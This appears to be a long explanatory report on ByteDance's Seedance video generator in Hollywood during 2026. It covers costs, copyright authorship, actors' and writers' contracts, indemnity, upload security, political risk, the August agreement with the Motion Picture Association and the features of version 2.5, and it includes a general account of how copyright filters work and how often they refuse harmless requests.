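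ByteDance's speed test of version 1.0 gives a rough idea of computing costs. At that speed, generating a minute of silent 1080p video takes about 8.3 minutes on one Nvidia L20 chip. For that to cost $9, the chip would have to rent for about $65 an hour, many times the usual rate. Version 2.0 generates sound, takes more references and may be a much larger model, so its computing costs could be several times higher and still fit within the price. Besides running the model, ByteDance has to recover the cost of training it and paying the people who build and sell it.

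According to a June headline on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Seedance 2.0's revenue exceeded 1 billion yuan in a single month. Tan Dai said the rumoured figures were too high, but even with revenue of 1 billion yuan a month, Seedance could be losing money.

Seedance 2.0's list price was about ten times the 0.1 yuan a second that MiniMax charges for H3. That gap may not mean ByteDance has a comfortable margin, because MiniMax may be selling H3 at a loss. 钛媒体 reports that MiniMax earned little from releasing H3 openly and hoped to gain market share or a good reputation.

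ByteDance subsidises some independent creators and AI studios with free monthly credits, so they pay less than the list price, and possibly nothing. If ByteDance also finances films, as it has discussed in private, it may pay for the footage its own model generates. A filmmaker who copies their methods without such an arrangement could therefore face a much larger bill.

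## Why major studios held back from approving it

In a July 2026 Los Angeles Times article, which ran in the Miami Herald, two people in the film business gave very different impressions of how the studios treated Seedance. Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer, said that studios which hadn't approved the model allowed it "with a wink and a nod", which he compared to "don't ask, don't tell". Amit Jain, who runs Luma, an American company that makes a competing video model, said there was "no way" Disney would use ByteDance's model for the next *Snow White*.

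Jain has an obvious interest in studios ruling out Seedance, because those studios could become Luma customers. Luma sells software to Hollywood and has separately funded a production services company that teaches filmmakers to make hybrid AI films with its tools. The article mentions no such stake for Kuwahara, but he named no studio and didn't say how he knew. As an animation producer, he would mostly hear about artists and outside contractors, and a studio's lawyers may know nothing about their habits.

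The two accounts can be reconciled. Kuwahara was describing use without permission, while Jain meant finished shots in a major release. Jain conceded that studios might use Chinese models for some work before filming, such as trying out visual ideas. An artist could use Seedance to show a director how a chase might look, even if the studio's legal department refused to allow any Seedance footage in the film. The people using the model are presumably artists and producers, while lawyers wrote the cease-and-desist letters, so what The Decoder's *Hollywood wants Seedance banned and reportedly also wants to keep using it* makes sound like hypocrisy may be a difference between departments.

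Better evidence may come from the lawsuit that Disney, Universal and Warner brought against Midjourney. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some data on their own use of AI. The data might show whether anyone at those studios used Seedance, though Midjourney's lawyers would see it first and the public might never see it.

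### Written rules at Netflix and Moonbug

Netflix, which threatened to sue ByteDance in February, has published rules for the companies that make its programmes. Willison (2025) quotes the main principles. A generative tool must not store, reuse or train on production material. Its output should be temporary and stay out of the finished programme, and nobody may use it to replace a performance or union work without consent. A company that can't confirm all of this has to ask Netflix, which may require written approval.

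ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* reports that any generated material in the final product needs written approval in advance, while using AI to come up with ideas is generally acceptable. Jain made a similar distinction. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that partners also have to tell Netflix how they intend to use AI, which leaves less room for Kuwahara's wink. A contractor who quietly generated a shot with Seedance would be breaking a customer's rules, though some may do it anyway.

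None of the quoted principles depends on a supplier's nationality, so Seedance could in theory pass if ByteDance accepted the data conditions and Netflix approved the particular use.

404 Media's *CoComelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI* describes a detailed procedure at Moonbug, which makes the children's series *CoComelon*. Employees first test a tool on generic characters and settings that Moonbug created for testing. They then need approval from the legal department, after which they must record every use, including the prompts. People, not software, must design important props and franchise-specific worlds. Moonbug isn't a major Hollywood studio, but its rules are a good guide to what a studio worries about: leaks during testing, claims by other rights holders, and weak ownership of its own characters.

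### Who owns a generated shot

A studio can earn money from a film for decades because copyright lets it stop others from copying the film. U.S. copyright requires a human author, so a studio may be unable to stop anyone from copying a shot that Seedance generated.

On an ordinary film, the camera operator and the designers are human authors whose contracts give the studio the rights to their work. Seedance isn't a human author, so it has no rights to transfer. The US Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) that prompts alone don't make the user the author of the output, given how current systems work. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and the system largely determines how to express them.

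The Office demonstrated users' lack of control by asking Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini supplied them, along with a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the prompt again, it got a very different cat. Seedance also produces a different video each time it starts from new random noise. The Office thought the lack of control was even clearer when a system rewrites the user's prompt internally, as Seedance 1.0 does.

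Effort doesn't establish authorship either. The Copyright Office compared revising and rerunning a prompt to "re-rolling" dice, and it doesn't regard picking one output as a creative act. By this reasoning, the 115,446 generation records behind *Hell Grind* are not evidence of authorship in any single shot.

Some commenters on the Office's inquiry objected that chance plays a part in other protected works. Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land, and a wildlife photographer with a fixed camera can't control when an animal walks past. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied them with his own movements, and that the photographer chose the angle and exposure. This answer is reasonable for a two-line prompt but less convincing for the *Hell Grind* crew, who specified camera positions, floor plans and the movement of a jaw, although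 Seedance could still ignore any of those instructions.

A filmmaker has a better claim to copyright when human work remains visible in the output. The Copyright Office registered a picture that an artist had made by giving an AI system her own drawing of a mask with roses, because the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the flowers were still clear. The registration covered only what remained of the drawing. The Office refused to register a picture that an app had made by applying the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* to a photograph, which was no longer clearly visible in the result.

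Copyright can also cover how a person selects and arranges AI-generated material. The Copyright Office protected a comic book's combination of human text and generated pictures, but not the pictures themselves. It also wrote that a film with generated effects or backgrounds is copyrightable as a whole, even if the effects on their own are not.

#### A film with a human script and generated images

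Suppose a screenwriter writes a feature, a director generates all 1,000 shots from text prompts, and an editor cuts them to a human composer's score. The script and the score have ordinary copyright, and the editor's choice and ordering of the shots should be protected too. Anyone who put the whole film online would be copying that human work, so the studio could sue.

But an advertiser could probably copy a silent ten-second shot of the lighthouse in a storm, because it contains no dialogue or music and none of the editing, and no human determined the shape of the waves.

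The keeper's appearance could be a more expensive problem. Her name, history and lines come from the script, but if Seedance invented her face and coat from a general description, a toy company might be able to sell a doll that looked like her under another name. An independent filmmaker might accept that risk, but a company like Disney, which makes much of its money from characters, would be much less likely to accept it.

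The studio could reduce the problem by having an artist draw the keeper first and using the drawings as references. The artist's design would have its own copyright, whether or not the individual shots could be copyrighted. Kavan Cardoza did something similar with photographs of himself, and he has copyrighted his script and characters, according to the Los Angeles Times.

#### What could change the rule

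The main case to watch is Jason Allen's. In 2022 Allen won a prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he had made with Midjourney and then altered in Photoshop. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because he wouldn't exclude the part Midjourney had generated. In *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a January court brief, the Office wrote that he could probably have registered the picture if he had limited his claim. Allen has asked a federal court to overturn the refusal and was still awaiting a ruling in early July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). If he wins by arguing that extensive prompting is authorship, studios could claim copyright in far more of what Seedance generates.

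The US Supreme Court has not yet ruled on whether copyright requires a human author. On 2 March 2026 it declined to hear an appeal by Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who wanted his "Creativity Machine" recognised as the author of a picture (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Thaler's case was easy in one respect because he claimed no human contribution, whereas a filmmaker always makes some. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case.

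The Copyright Office now routinely registers works that combine human and AI material. It had registered hundreds by January 2025 and more than 6,000 by April 2026, according to *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works* (Schliep, 2026). That is still a small number for an agency that examines about half a million applications a year. Applicants must disclaim any generated material that is more than trivial. A studio therefore has to track which parts of which shots came from a model, and a producer who follows "don't ask, don't tell" won't have those records.

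Other countries may give the same footage more protection. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that an image made with Stable Diffusion was protected by copyright because the user had chosen more than 150 prompts and then made adjustments. A Seedance shot could therefore be protected in China but not in the United States. Hollywood studios sell films in both countries, so they have to plan for the weaker protection.

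Filming actors first and then transforming the footage, as Jason Zada plans to do for *Terrarium*, should leave more human expression in each shot. Editing a clip piece by piece should too. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks tools that let a user control individual elements can lead to a copyrightable result, depending on the case. The copyright weakness is not particular to ByteDance, since shots generated with Google's Veo have it too.

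### The actors' and writers' contracts

The SAG-AFTRA contract with the studios took effect on 1 July 2026 and runs for four years. Members approved it with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily. It makes generated performers slower to use and possibly expensive, but doesn't ban them. The rules depend on what the audience sees and hears. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the terms.

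| On screen | Term in the contract | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A hired actor, recreated from a scan or from the film's own footage | Employment-based digital replica | Consent for changes that go beyond what the actor was given, performed or recorded |
| A replica the producer didn't create, such as one the actor already had | Independently created digital replica | Consent, at least the day rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them |
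| An invented person who looks real, with no human voice | Synthetic | Notice to the union, bargaining, and "significant additional value" |
| An invented person with a human voice | Outside the definition of a Synthetic | The contract's terms for the voice performer |

A generated likeness of Brad Pitt wouldn't count as a Synthetic, because people can recognise him, and a studio would need his consent to use it. The rules on Synthetics apply to the actors Cardoza hopes to generate one day, who would not resemble any particular person.

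To use a Synthetic in a role that a human would otherwise play, a producer must show that it brings "significant additional value" to the film and that a digital replica of a union actor wouldn't do as well. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, gave an example in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. If a producer argued that a stunt was too dangerous for a human, the union would ask why the film couldn't use a replica of a performer, who would have to agree and be paid. These requirements would make it hard to justify replacing the two stuntmen in a scene like the Pitt and Cruise fight.

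The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator would have to. Crabtree-Ireland expects bargaining and any arbitration to take about a month. If the producer loses, the damages for using a generated actor can be higher than what a human would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland called the uncertainty "itself a deterrent". He is probably right about big studios, which plan their shoots far ahead, but nobody has tested the new clause.

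The union had been expected to ask for a simpler remedy, the so-called Tilly Tax, named after the generated performer Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer using a Synthetic to pay the union what a member would have earned. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the studios wouldn't consider it because using such performers was still hypothetical for them. This supports Jain's account, at least for leading roles in studio productions, but the studios were negotiating and had a reason to make the issue sound remote.

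The definition of a Synthetic leaves some room for Seedance. A producer can stay outside it by hiring someone to voice a generated character. It also doesn't seem to cover a cartoon animal or an obviously stylised figure, since a Synthetic has to give the clear impression of being a real performer, so Luc Besson's animated film would probably fall outside it. The studios also have only loose obligations for micro-dramas, where Seedance is strongest in China. If a major studio begins making them on more than an experimental basis, the union may ask for talks and, if those fail, publish recommendations.

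The contract doesn't bind a one-person production like Cardoza's unless he signs it. It would become a problem for him if a studio later adapted his series and had to recast generated characters with union actors.

The Writers Guild contract affects Seedance less. According to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA*, the contract runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps the AI protections that writers won in 2023, which stop studios from treating AI text as a writer's work. Under the main new provision, a company that licenses scripts, or the films made from them, to train a commercial AI system must notify the Guild in writing and, if asked, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. SAG-AFTRA obtained a similar right for performances, which applies when the studio is paid for the licence.

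Neither clause stops a studio from generating pictures for a script. The clauses would matter if a studio wanted to settle its dispute with ByteDance by selling it training material, because the unions would then ask for a share.

Both contracts apply equally to American and Chinese tools. ByteDance can't negotiate them away, but it could make them easier to follow by giving producers a reliable record of every reference and take, so they can show an arbitrator how a character was made.

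### Who pays if somebody sues

A studio that releases a film is responsible for everything in it. If a background character in a generated street scene looks like another studio's superhero, that other studio can sue the film's distributor as well as ByteDance. Not having asked for a superhero would be no defence. VN.ai's October test suggests that this could happen with any supplier's model.

Before releasing a film, distributors usually require errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims that the film used someone's work or likeness without permission. To get it, a producer has to show that the script, music, clips and other material have been cleared. A producer can find a song's owner and buy a licence, but a Seedance shot has no list of sources to clear. The insurer would have to rely on the producer's checks and the supplier's promises, and it could charge more or exclude the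 generated footage.

The supplier can offer an indemnity, a promise to pay if a customer is sued over the output. Adobe and Google have offered business customers indemnities for some of their generative AI since 2023. Indemnities commonly exclude customers who deliberately try to copy something or who upload material they have no right to use. A studio would also want to know whether the indemnity covers a whole film's losses or only the fee it paid for the software.

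An indemnity from ByteDance could be worth more than one from a start-up, because ByteDance can pay a large judgment. A studio would want the indemnity to come from a ByteDance company with assets in the United States, so that it could collect. But ByteDance blamed users for infringement in February, so it has little reason to cover a customer's infringement costs. A firm indemnity in a studio contract would be better evidence of ByteDance's confidence in its training data than another statement about respecting intellectual property.

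Disney and the other studios that sent letters could also weaken their own legal position by using Seedance. If Disney made a film with a model it had accused of containing "a pirated library" of its characters, ByteDance's lawyers would bring it up in any lawsuit, much as Midjourney's have tried to do with the studios' other AI work. Quiet use by contractors could do the same damage, and the studio wouldn't even have a contract with ByteDance. The August agreement with the Motion Picture Association might make an official purchase less awkward, but it couldn't stop claims by copyright owners outside the association.

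Choosing an American supplier doesn't solve the problem of training data. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* reports that Evox Productions, a car photography company, has sued Runway and two other firms, alleging that they trained image generators on at least 100,000 of its photographs. The suit doesn't concern Runway's video models, but a studio's lawyers would still have to ask Runway about its training data, as they do ByteDance.

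### Where the scripts and footage go

Seedance's ability to copy from uploaded references is its most useful feature for filmmakers and the riskiest for a studio's secrets. The uploaded files could show an unannounced costume or a film's ending. Because the model runs on machines the studio doesn't control, the studio has to know how long the supplier keeps the files, who can open them and whether they will become training data.

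Netflix bars partners from putting scripts, production images, unreleased material or cast details into a tool without explicit approval, according to TV Technology. It also wants them to use secured business accounts where possible. An artist who tries Seedance through a personal CapCut subscription would probably break both rules with the first upload, so the quiet use Kuwahara described may be the least secure way for a studio to use the model.

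The actors' contract also requires producers to limit access to digital replicas to people with a legitimate business need, and to make commercially reasonable efforts to protect the replicas from copying. BytePlus lets approved customers use a real person's face with that person's permission, but the permission doesn't settle who at ByteDance can see the files, so a producer would need written terms specifying who can.

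The risk to uploaded material is the easiest obstacle to remove by contract. ByteDance could promise to delete uploads after each run, never train on them, and process them on servers in the United States, and it could let an outside firm check. A studio could also follow Moonbug's example and test the model with characters it doesn't mind losing, which would be enough to judge how Seedance handles motion or light without exposing confidential material.

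Buying Seedance through an American company isn't enough by itself to protect a studio's footage. Adobe, Runway and Amazon's cloud service all offer some form of access, but a studio can't tell from the seller's name whose computers process the footage. The strongest protection is to run the model on the studio's own machines, which is possible with MiniMax's H3. H3 is also Chinese, but a studio mainly worried about leaks might still prefer it to an American model that runs only on the supplier's servers. A studio suing MiniMax would have other reasons to avoid H3.

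### The political risk

Americans could buy Seedance openly in July 2026, so the studios' political worry was mostly about what might happen later. ByteDance has a more difficult history with the US government than other Chinese AI suppliers. A 2024 law required it to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. When the deadline came in January 2025, ByteDance's video editor, CapCut, went offline in the United States along with TikTok. Both returned, but the sudden shutdown gave studios reason to worry about losing Seedance partway through a film.

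Such an interruption would hurt a film more than it would hurt most software projects. If Seedance became unavailable after six months of work, the studio would keep the finished shots but couldn't make new ones with quite the same faces, since another model might change details such as the keeper's nose. Using Seedance only for planning avoids most of this risk, because the crew no longer needs a rough version of a scene once they have seen it. This also supports Jain's view of where Chinese models might be acceptable.

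Political pressure on Seedance itself has so far been about copyright. The complaint from Senators Welch and Blackburn would be much weaker if ByteDance paid for its training material, but suspicion of Chinese technology would remain. Axios treated Seedance as part of China's effort to catch up with the United States in AI, and reported that Chinese open-source models had grown from almost nothing in mid-2024 to about a third of AI use by the end of 2025, by one company's count. Dan Neely, chief executive of the AI company Vermillio, told Axios that the real issue was "who sets the default".

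Axios took this to mean that Beijing could end up controlling the standard rules for AI and copyright. That seems exaggerated for Hollywood, since American courts decide what a studio may release in the United States, whoever made the software. A more ordinary risk is that a studio would have to explain to politicians or the press why it sent an actor's face to a Chinese company. No contract term from ByteDance can fully remove that risk. Letting an American company run the model on its own machines might help, though ByteDance would have to trust that company with its most valuable software.

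American suppliers can also withdraw a product, as OpenAI did with Sora. OpenAI gave its API customers six months' notice, but a government ban might give a studio much less.

### What a studio would gain by taking the risk

Google, Adobe, Runway and Luma can't give a studio copyright in a generated shot or exempt the studio from union contracts, but they have an advantage over ByteDance on the other three obstacles. They are American companies, which lowers the political risk. Google and Adobe have experience selling to large businesses with demanding lawyers, and both have promised some indemnity in writing. Luma also supports a company that trains film crews, and that training may matter more to a studio than a slightly better picture. However, Adobe's indemnity for its own models wouldn't automatically cover Seedance, even though Adobe sells both in Firefly.

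Seedance was cheaper than Veo, but the saving would be small for a major studio. At the prices reported in July, generating all the footage for *Hell Grind*, including the discarded clips, would have cost roughly $52,000 to $157,000 with Seedance and about $138,000 to $415,000 for the same number of seconds with Veo. The largest possible saving is therefore about $260,000, which is a quarter of one per cent of a $100 million budget and could be less than the legal fees from a dispute over one shot.

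Quality is a better reason for a studio to take the risk. If Seedance could produce a battle scene that no American model could match, the studio might save millions on effects, and its lawyers would have a reason to negotiate over data and indemnity. Seedance led the American models in blind votes in the spring, but a studio that waited until November would have had an American model that voters liked at least as well.

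## The August 2026 copyright agreement with the Motion Picture Association

On 17 August 2026, just under six months after the MPA sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, the two sides announced a memorandum of understanding on guardrails for Seedance and the image generator Seedream. The announcement showed studios that ByteDance was cooperating with Hollywood's trade association, but it disclosed almost none of the memorandum's terms.

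### What the two sides announced

Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) gives the fullest account of the memorandum. The agreement reflects "a shared framework" for keeping strong guardrails on models that ByteDance offers through TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut, Dreamina and others. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, said that months of talks had led to "meaningful guardrails" and that the two sides would "further fortify" them.

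ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, who had received Disney's and Warner's letters in February, called the memorandum "an important framework for continued collaboration". He thanked "the MPA and its members", which suggests that some studios took part in the talks directly. DoNews quotes a ByteDance statement promising to protect creative content in markets worldwide, so the agreement isn't limited to the United States.

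In February the MPA told ByteDance that it needed "far more than general statements". Neither side has published more than general statements, though the MPA may have received more in private.

The services named are mostly consumer apps. The list omits BytePlus and Volcano Engine, though the phrase "among others" could include them, so filmmakers who use Seedance through Runway or Higgsfield still can't tell whether the same filters apply there. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the TikTok joint venture, in which ByteDance holds a minority stake.

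TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* describes the memorandum as a framework for how the models "can pull from existing film and TV properties". That sounds like a licence, which neither Rivkin nor Rogovin mentioned. MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) describes a framework to strengthen safeguards, which is closer to their statements.

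### The safeguards ByteDance has named

ByteDance restricted uploads of real faces before any studio had complained. According to Trivium China's *ByteDance stops uploads of human photos for seedance 2.0* (2026), published on 10 February, early test users reported that the company had banned uploads of photographs of real people a day after the model went viral. ByteDance gave no reason. Warner later accused AI companies of adding protections only after lawyers complain, which seems unfair to ByteDance, at least on faces.

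The ban also came before Ruairi Robinson posted the Pitt and Cruise clip, which makes it slightly harder to explain how he could have uploaded pictures of the two stars.

ByteDance gave the most detail about its safeguards in March, when it released version 2.0 abroad. The Next Web reported that, besides the invisible watermark and the block on real faces, CapCut would block unauthorised copyrighted characters, and clips would carry a visible watermark and Content Credentials, a standard label recording a file's origin. ByteDance also said it would look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints.

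TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) refers readers to the MPA's website for a description of the newer guardrails. But the May version of the relevant page, the Motion Picture Association's *Fostering Responsible Innovation*, had only one sentence on them, which credited ByteDance with taking the MPA's feedback and adding guardrails but didn't name any.

| Date | Safeguards | Who described them |
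|---|---|---|
| By 10 February | Ban on uploading photographs of real people | Early test users |
| March, version 2.0 | Blocks on real faces and protected characters, watermarks, Content Credentials, monitoring | ByteDance |
| By May | "New guardrails", not specified | The MPA |
| August, version 2.5 | "Continued advances in IP protections", not specified | The MPA and ByteDance |

The praise has become warmer but less detailed. Leaving out detail may be justified, since a precise public description of a filter would help people evade it. But ByteDance could publish how often its filters fail without explaining how they work.

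### How filters of this kind work

ByteDance hasn't published the design of its filters. Companies generally check a request at several points, starting with the prompt. The simplest check compares the prompt's words with a list of names. A better one uses a language model to interpret the whole prompt, which also helps it let through a harmless sentence that contains a listed name.

Next come the uploaded references. To enforce a ban on real faces, software has to find a face and decide whether it belongs to a real person. To allow an actor who has given permission, it also has to match the face with an approved one. For characters, a common method uses a network that turns each picture into a long list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The filter then measures how closely the upload's list, $a$, points in the same direction as a protected character's, $b$:

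$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the protected character's list was (0.6, 0.8). An upload at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, and one at (1, 0) would have a similarity of 0.6. A filter that blocked everything above 0.9 would stop only the first upload. Lowering the limit to 0.5 would stop both, even if the second showed an original superhero with a vaguely similar cape.

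The third check is done on the finished clip, frame by frame or on a sample of frames. It is the only one of these checks that can catch a character nobody asked for, such as Batman appearing when a user requests a masked vigilante. However, rejecting a clip at this stage wastes the computing time used to generate it.

Marking the file helps people trace a clip but doesn't stop anyone from making an infringing one. Content Credentials are data attached to the file, while an invisible watermark is part of the picture. Producers can't release a feature with a visible watermark in the corner, so they would need an exemption. ByteDance may well give one to API customers, but the March announcement concerned CapCut.

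### What the filters cost honest users

Strict filters also refuse harmless requests. Suppose, using hypothetical rates, that 1% of 100,000 requests are for protected characters, and that a filter stops 95% of those but wrongly refuses 2% of the rest. It would block 950 infringing requests, let 50 through, and refuse 1,980 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Even a filter with a low error rate can make more mistaken refusals than correct ones when most requests are harmless.

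The Decoder reported in March that ByteDance's new filters were causing trouble in China, where paying users complained about the treatment of harmless prompts. The problem could be worse for films than for casual clips because filmmakers upload so much. ByteDance Seed advertises up to 50 reference files per run for version 2.5. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a full set would be

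$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

With the four pictures of the lighthouse keeper, it would be only about 4%. In practice the mistakes wouldn't be independent, since a filter that misclassified one picture of her as a real woman would probably block the others too. A director could then be unable to use this fictional character at all.

### Whether version 2.5 still produces protected characters

The first reported test was favourable. WorldPing's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, a brief on an exclusive in the trade publication Deadline, reports that research found version 2.5 "successfully blocking" attempts to copy Hollywood's property. WorldPing doesn't name the researchers or give the number of prompts, so the result is hard to weigh. The brief was online by 12 August, five days before the memorandum, so the signing can't have caused the improvement. The studios' letters and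 the months of talks are more likely causes.

VN.ai's less reassuring test in October found that blocking had improved but was still incomplete. VN.ai sells copyright checks, so it benefits if companies believe they need them. Its finding is still compatible with Deadline's, because a filter that blocks nearly everything in one test can miss something in another.

A filter could block every prompt in a small test and still miss many in public use. If it missed 3% of attempts, a tester who tried 100 prompts would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$. Among a million attempts by the public, the same filter would let through 30,000 clips. A useful test would therefore need thousands of prompts and would have to cover the API as well as CapCut. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a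 perfect score for protecting copyright.

Neither result is enough to determine how well version 2.5 protects real people. SAG-AFTRA had complained about the use of both voices and likenesses, but The Next Web doesn't mention voices in its list of the March safeguards.

### Whether the memorandum binds ByteDance

A memorandum of understanding can be a contract or only a statement of intent. To decide which, an American court would look at whether the parties meant to be bound and whether the terms were definite enough to enforce. If ByteDance had promised to block a list of characters by a certain date and failed to, the MPA could sue for breach of contract without having to prove infringement. A promise of "continued collaboration" would be very hard to enforce. Nearly all the public wording is similarly vague, so the memorandum is probably closer to a statement of intent, unless the private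 text is much firmer.

The announcement also doesn't mention any release of past claims. The MPA couldn't give up its members' claims without their authority. American copyright law generally gives an owner three years to sue, so Disney or Netflix could still sue until early 2029 over clips from February 2026. A studio that had just helped negotiate guardrails probably wouldn't do so without a serious new grievance.

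If a studio sued, the guardrails might help ByteDance defend against a claim of wilful infringement, but they could also help the studio prove vicarious liability. A company that advertises that it blocks Darth Vader would struggle to argue that it has no control over what users make.

### Training data and payment

The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* distinguishes the complaint about Seedance's output from the complaint about its training data, and concludes that the memorandum deals mainly with the output. That is a fair reading, since the announcement is entirely about guardrails. The article also points out that the studios are "not obviously being paid" for anything the models have already learned from their films.

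The article calls output filters "the easy part", which is true only by comparison, since none of the models in VN.ai's test blocked everything. But a company can improve a filter from week to week. To remove a studio's films from what the model has learned, ByteDance would probably have to train a new model without them, at great expense. A licence would be simpler, and it would also let ByteDance give studio lawyers a better answer about Seedance's origins than any guardrail could.

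The lack of a licence also matters to the unions. Their new right to talks applies only when a studio licenses work for training, so an agreement that only blocks characters does not trigger it.

### Performers and other owners

SAG-AFTRA had sided with the studios in February, but its complaint went beyond copyright. As SHOOTonline reported, the union said Seedance 2.0 disregarded "law, ethics, industry standards and basic principles of consent". In their August statements, Rivkin and Rogovin discussed intellectual property and rightsholders but did not mention consent or performers. Actors may still benefit from the block on real faces, but ByteDance could relax the block without breaking any promise it has publicly made to the union.

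The Motion Picture Association has urged Congress to give performers firmer protection by passing the NO FAKES Act, a bipartisan bill against unauthorised digital replicas of people. The association also supports exceptions for parody and satire, so people might still dispute whether a clip that its maker calls "a dumb joke" qualifies.

Copyright owners outside the MPA are in a similar position. Japan opened an inquiry into Seedance clips that resembled anime, according to The Next Web, and the memorandum doesn't appear to give Japanese studios any rights. Independent filmmakers could be worse off, because a filter needs examples of the characters it should protect. The big studios can supply pictures of Spider-Man. Kavan Cardoza, one of Seedance's most devoted users, has copyrighted the characters in his YouTube series, but Seedance might still copy them unless ByteDance accepts examples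 from people like him.

### Finding and proving a breach

The MPA says it continues to monitor for infringement, and ByteDance has promised to do the same. Neither has announced an outside audit, a deadline for removing clips or a penalty. The invisible watermark could help show whether an infringing clip predates a given safeguard, if it records when the clip was made and through which service. ByteDance hasn't said that the watermark records this, or that the MPA can read it.

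The Next Web warns that undisclosed guardrails are "easy to loosen quietly". ByteDance would have a commercial reason to loosen them if customers kept complaining about refusals. The MPA would probably notice many Spider-Man clips, as it did in February, but a small rise in the guardrails' failure rate would be much harder to detect without regular tests.

### The case for signing

The MPA got improved guardrails within six months without a lawsuit, while the suits against Midjourney and MiniMax were still unresolved. A court victory over ByteDance might have been worth more, but it would have come years later, after several more versions of Seedance. The Next Web considers the memorandum a notable win and expects the MPA to present it to other AI companies as a model.

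To reach the agreement, the Motion Picture Association gave up its demand that ByteDance simply stop. Senators Welch and Blackburn, who had suspected ByteDance of stalling, could point out that six months of talks gave it time to release Seedance in the United States, promote it at Cannes and launch version 2.5. But Deadline's report and VN.ai's test both found real improvement, which suggests that ByteDance was not merely stalling.

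The main benefit to ByteDance was probably respectability. It could now approach a studio as a company in talks with the MPA, instead of one that had ignored the MPA's letter. However, the memorandum doesn't approve Seedance for use in films, and a studio would still have to negotiate its own terms on indemnity and uploaded footage.

### Disney's deal with TikTok

Disney's August deal with TikTok, on the use of Disney characters and clips, is separate from the Motion Picture Association agreement, and it is unclear whether it involves Seedance. Permission to use a film clip on TikTok wouldn't by itself allow ByteDance to train a model on the film, or allow users to generate new scenes with its characters. Disney's earlier agreement with OpenAI explicitly covered generating characters in Sora, and a deal for Seedance would need similar terms.

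Both agreements could still apply within TikTok, because Seedance and Seedream power some of its AI features. A user might have Disney's permission to post a clip of Grogu, but the filter could reject the same clip if the user uploads it as a reference.

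## Longer clips, 4K output and foreign sales, July to December 2026

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026, 17 days before it announced the memorandum with the Motion Picture Association. The new version raised the maximum length of a take from 15 seconds to 30 and let filmmakers change part of a take while keeping the rest. A 4K version followed in the autumn. In November, Chinese media reported that half of Seedance's revenue now came from abroad.

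### Thirty-second takes, extensions and fifty references

A 30-second take is much longer than most shots in a finished film. The 253 shots in the first 22 minutes of *Hell Grind* averaged about five seconds. The extra length is useful mainly because the model can generate several shots in one run, with the same people in the same clothes. It also allows long unbroken camera moves. In one of ByteDance Seed's examples, a singer walks from her dressing room down a corridor with her dancers and onto the stage without a cut. Google's Gemini Omni Flash stopped at about 10 seconds, according to *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (Kobsik, 2026). ByteDance's advantage over Kling lasted only until October.

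A user can make longer scenes by extending a finished video repeatedly, so a five-minute scene would take ten runs. Extension was version 2.0's weakest task in ByteDance's own test. In the launch post for version 2.5, ByteDance promises that characters, settings and pacing will stay consistent, but it gives no scores. Each extension starts from generated footage, so a slight change to a face in the third run can carry over into the fourth. A director can probably limit this by supplying the original reference pictures each time.

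The limit on reference files rose from 15 to 50, made up of 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips. ByteDance's example of a classical concert uses 18 images, with separate ones for the hall, the singer, the pianist, the choir and the audience seating.

Being able to use a clay render as a reference may matter more to a film crew than the higher limit. A clay render is a 3D model of a scene, without colours or textures, in which a filmmaker can position the actors and move a virtual camera. Seedance copies the positions and camera path from the render and takes the appearance of people and places from pictures. 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* mentions plug-ins for Maya and Blender, two widely used 3D programs. The *Hell Grind* crew had to paste a written floor plan into every prompt to stop people from changing places. A clay render gives the model the same information much more exactly,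 but someone on the crew has to know how to build one.

### Changing three seconds of a shot

Version 2.5 accepts instructions tied to particular seconds of a clip. A user can write them into the original prompt or use them afterwards to change part of the result.

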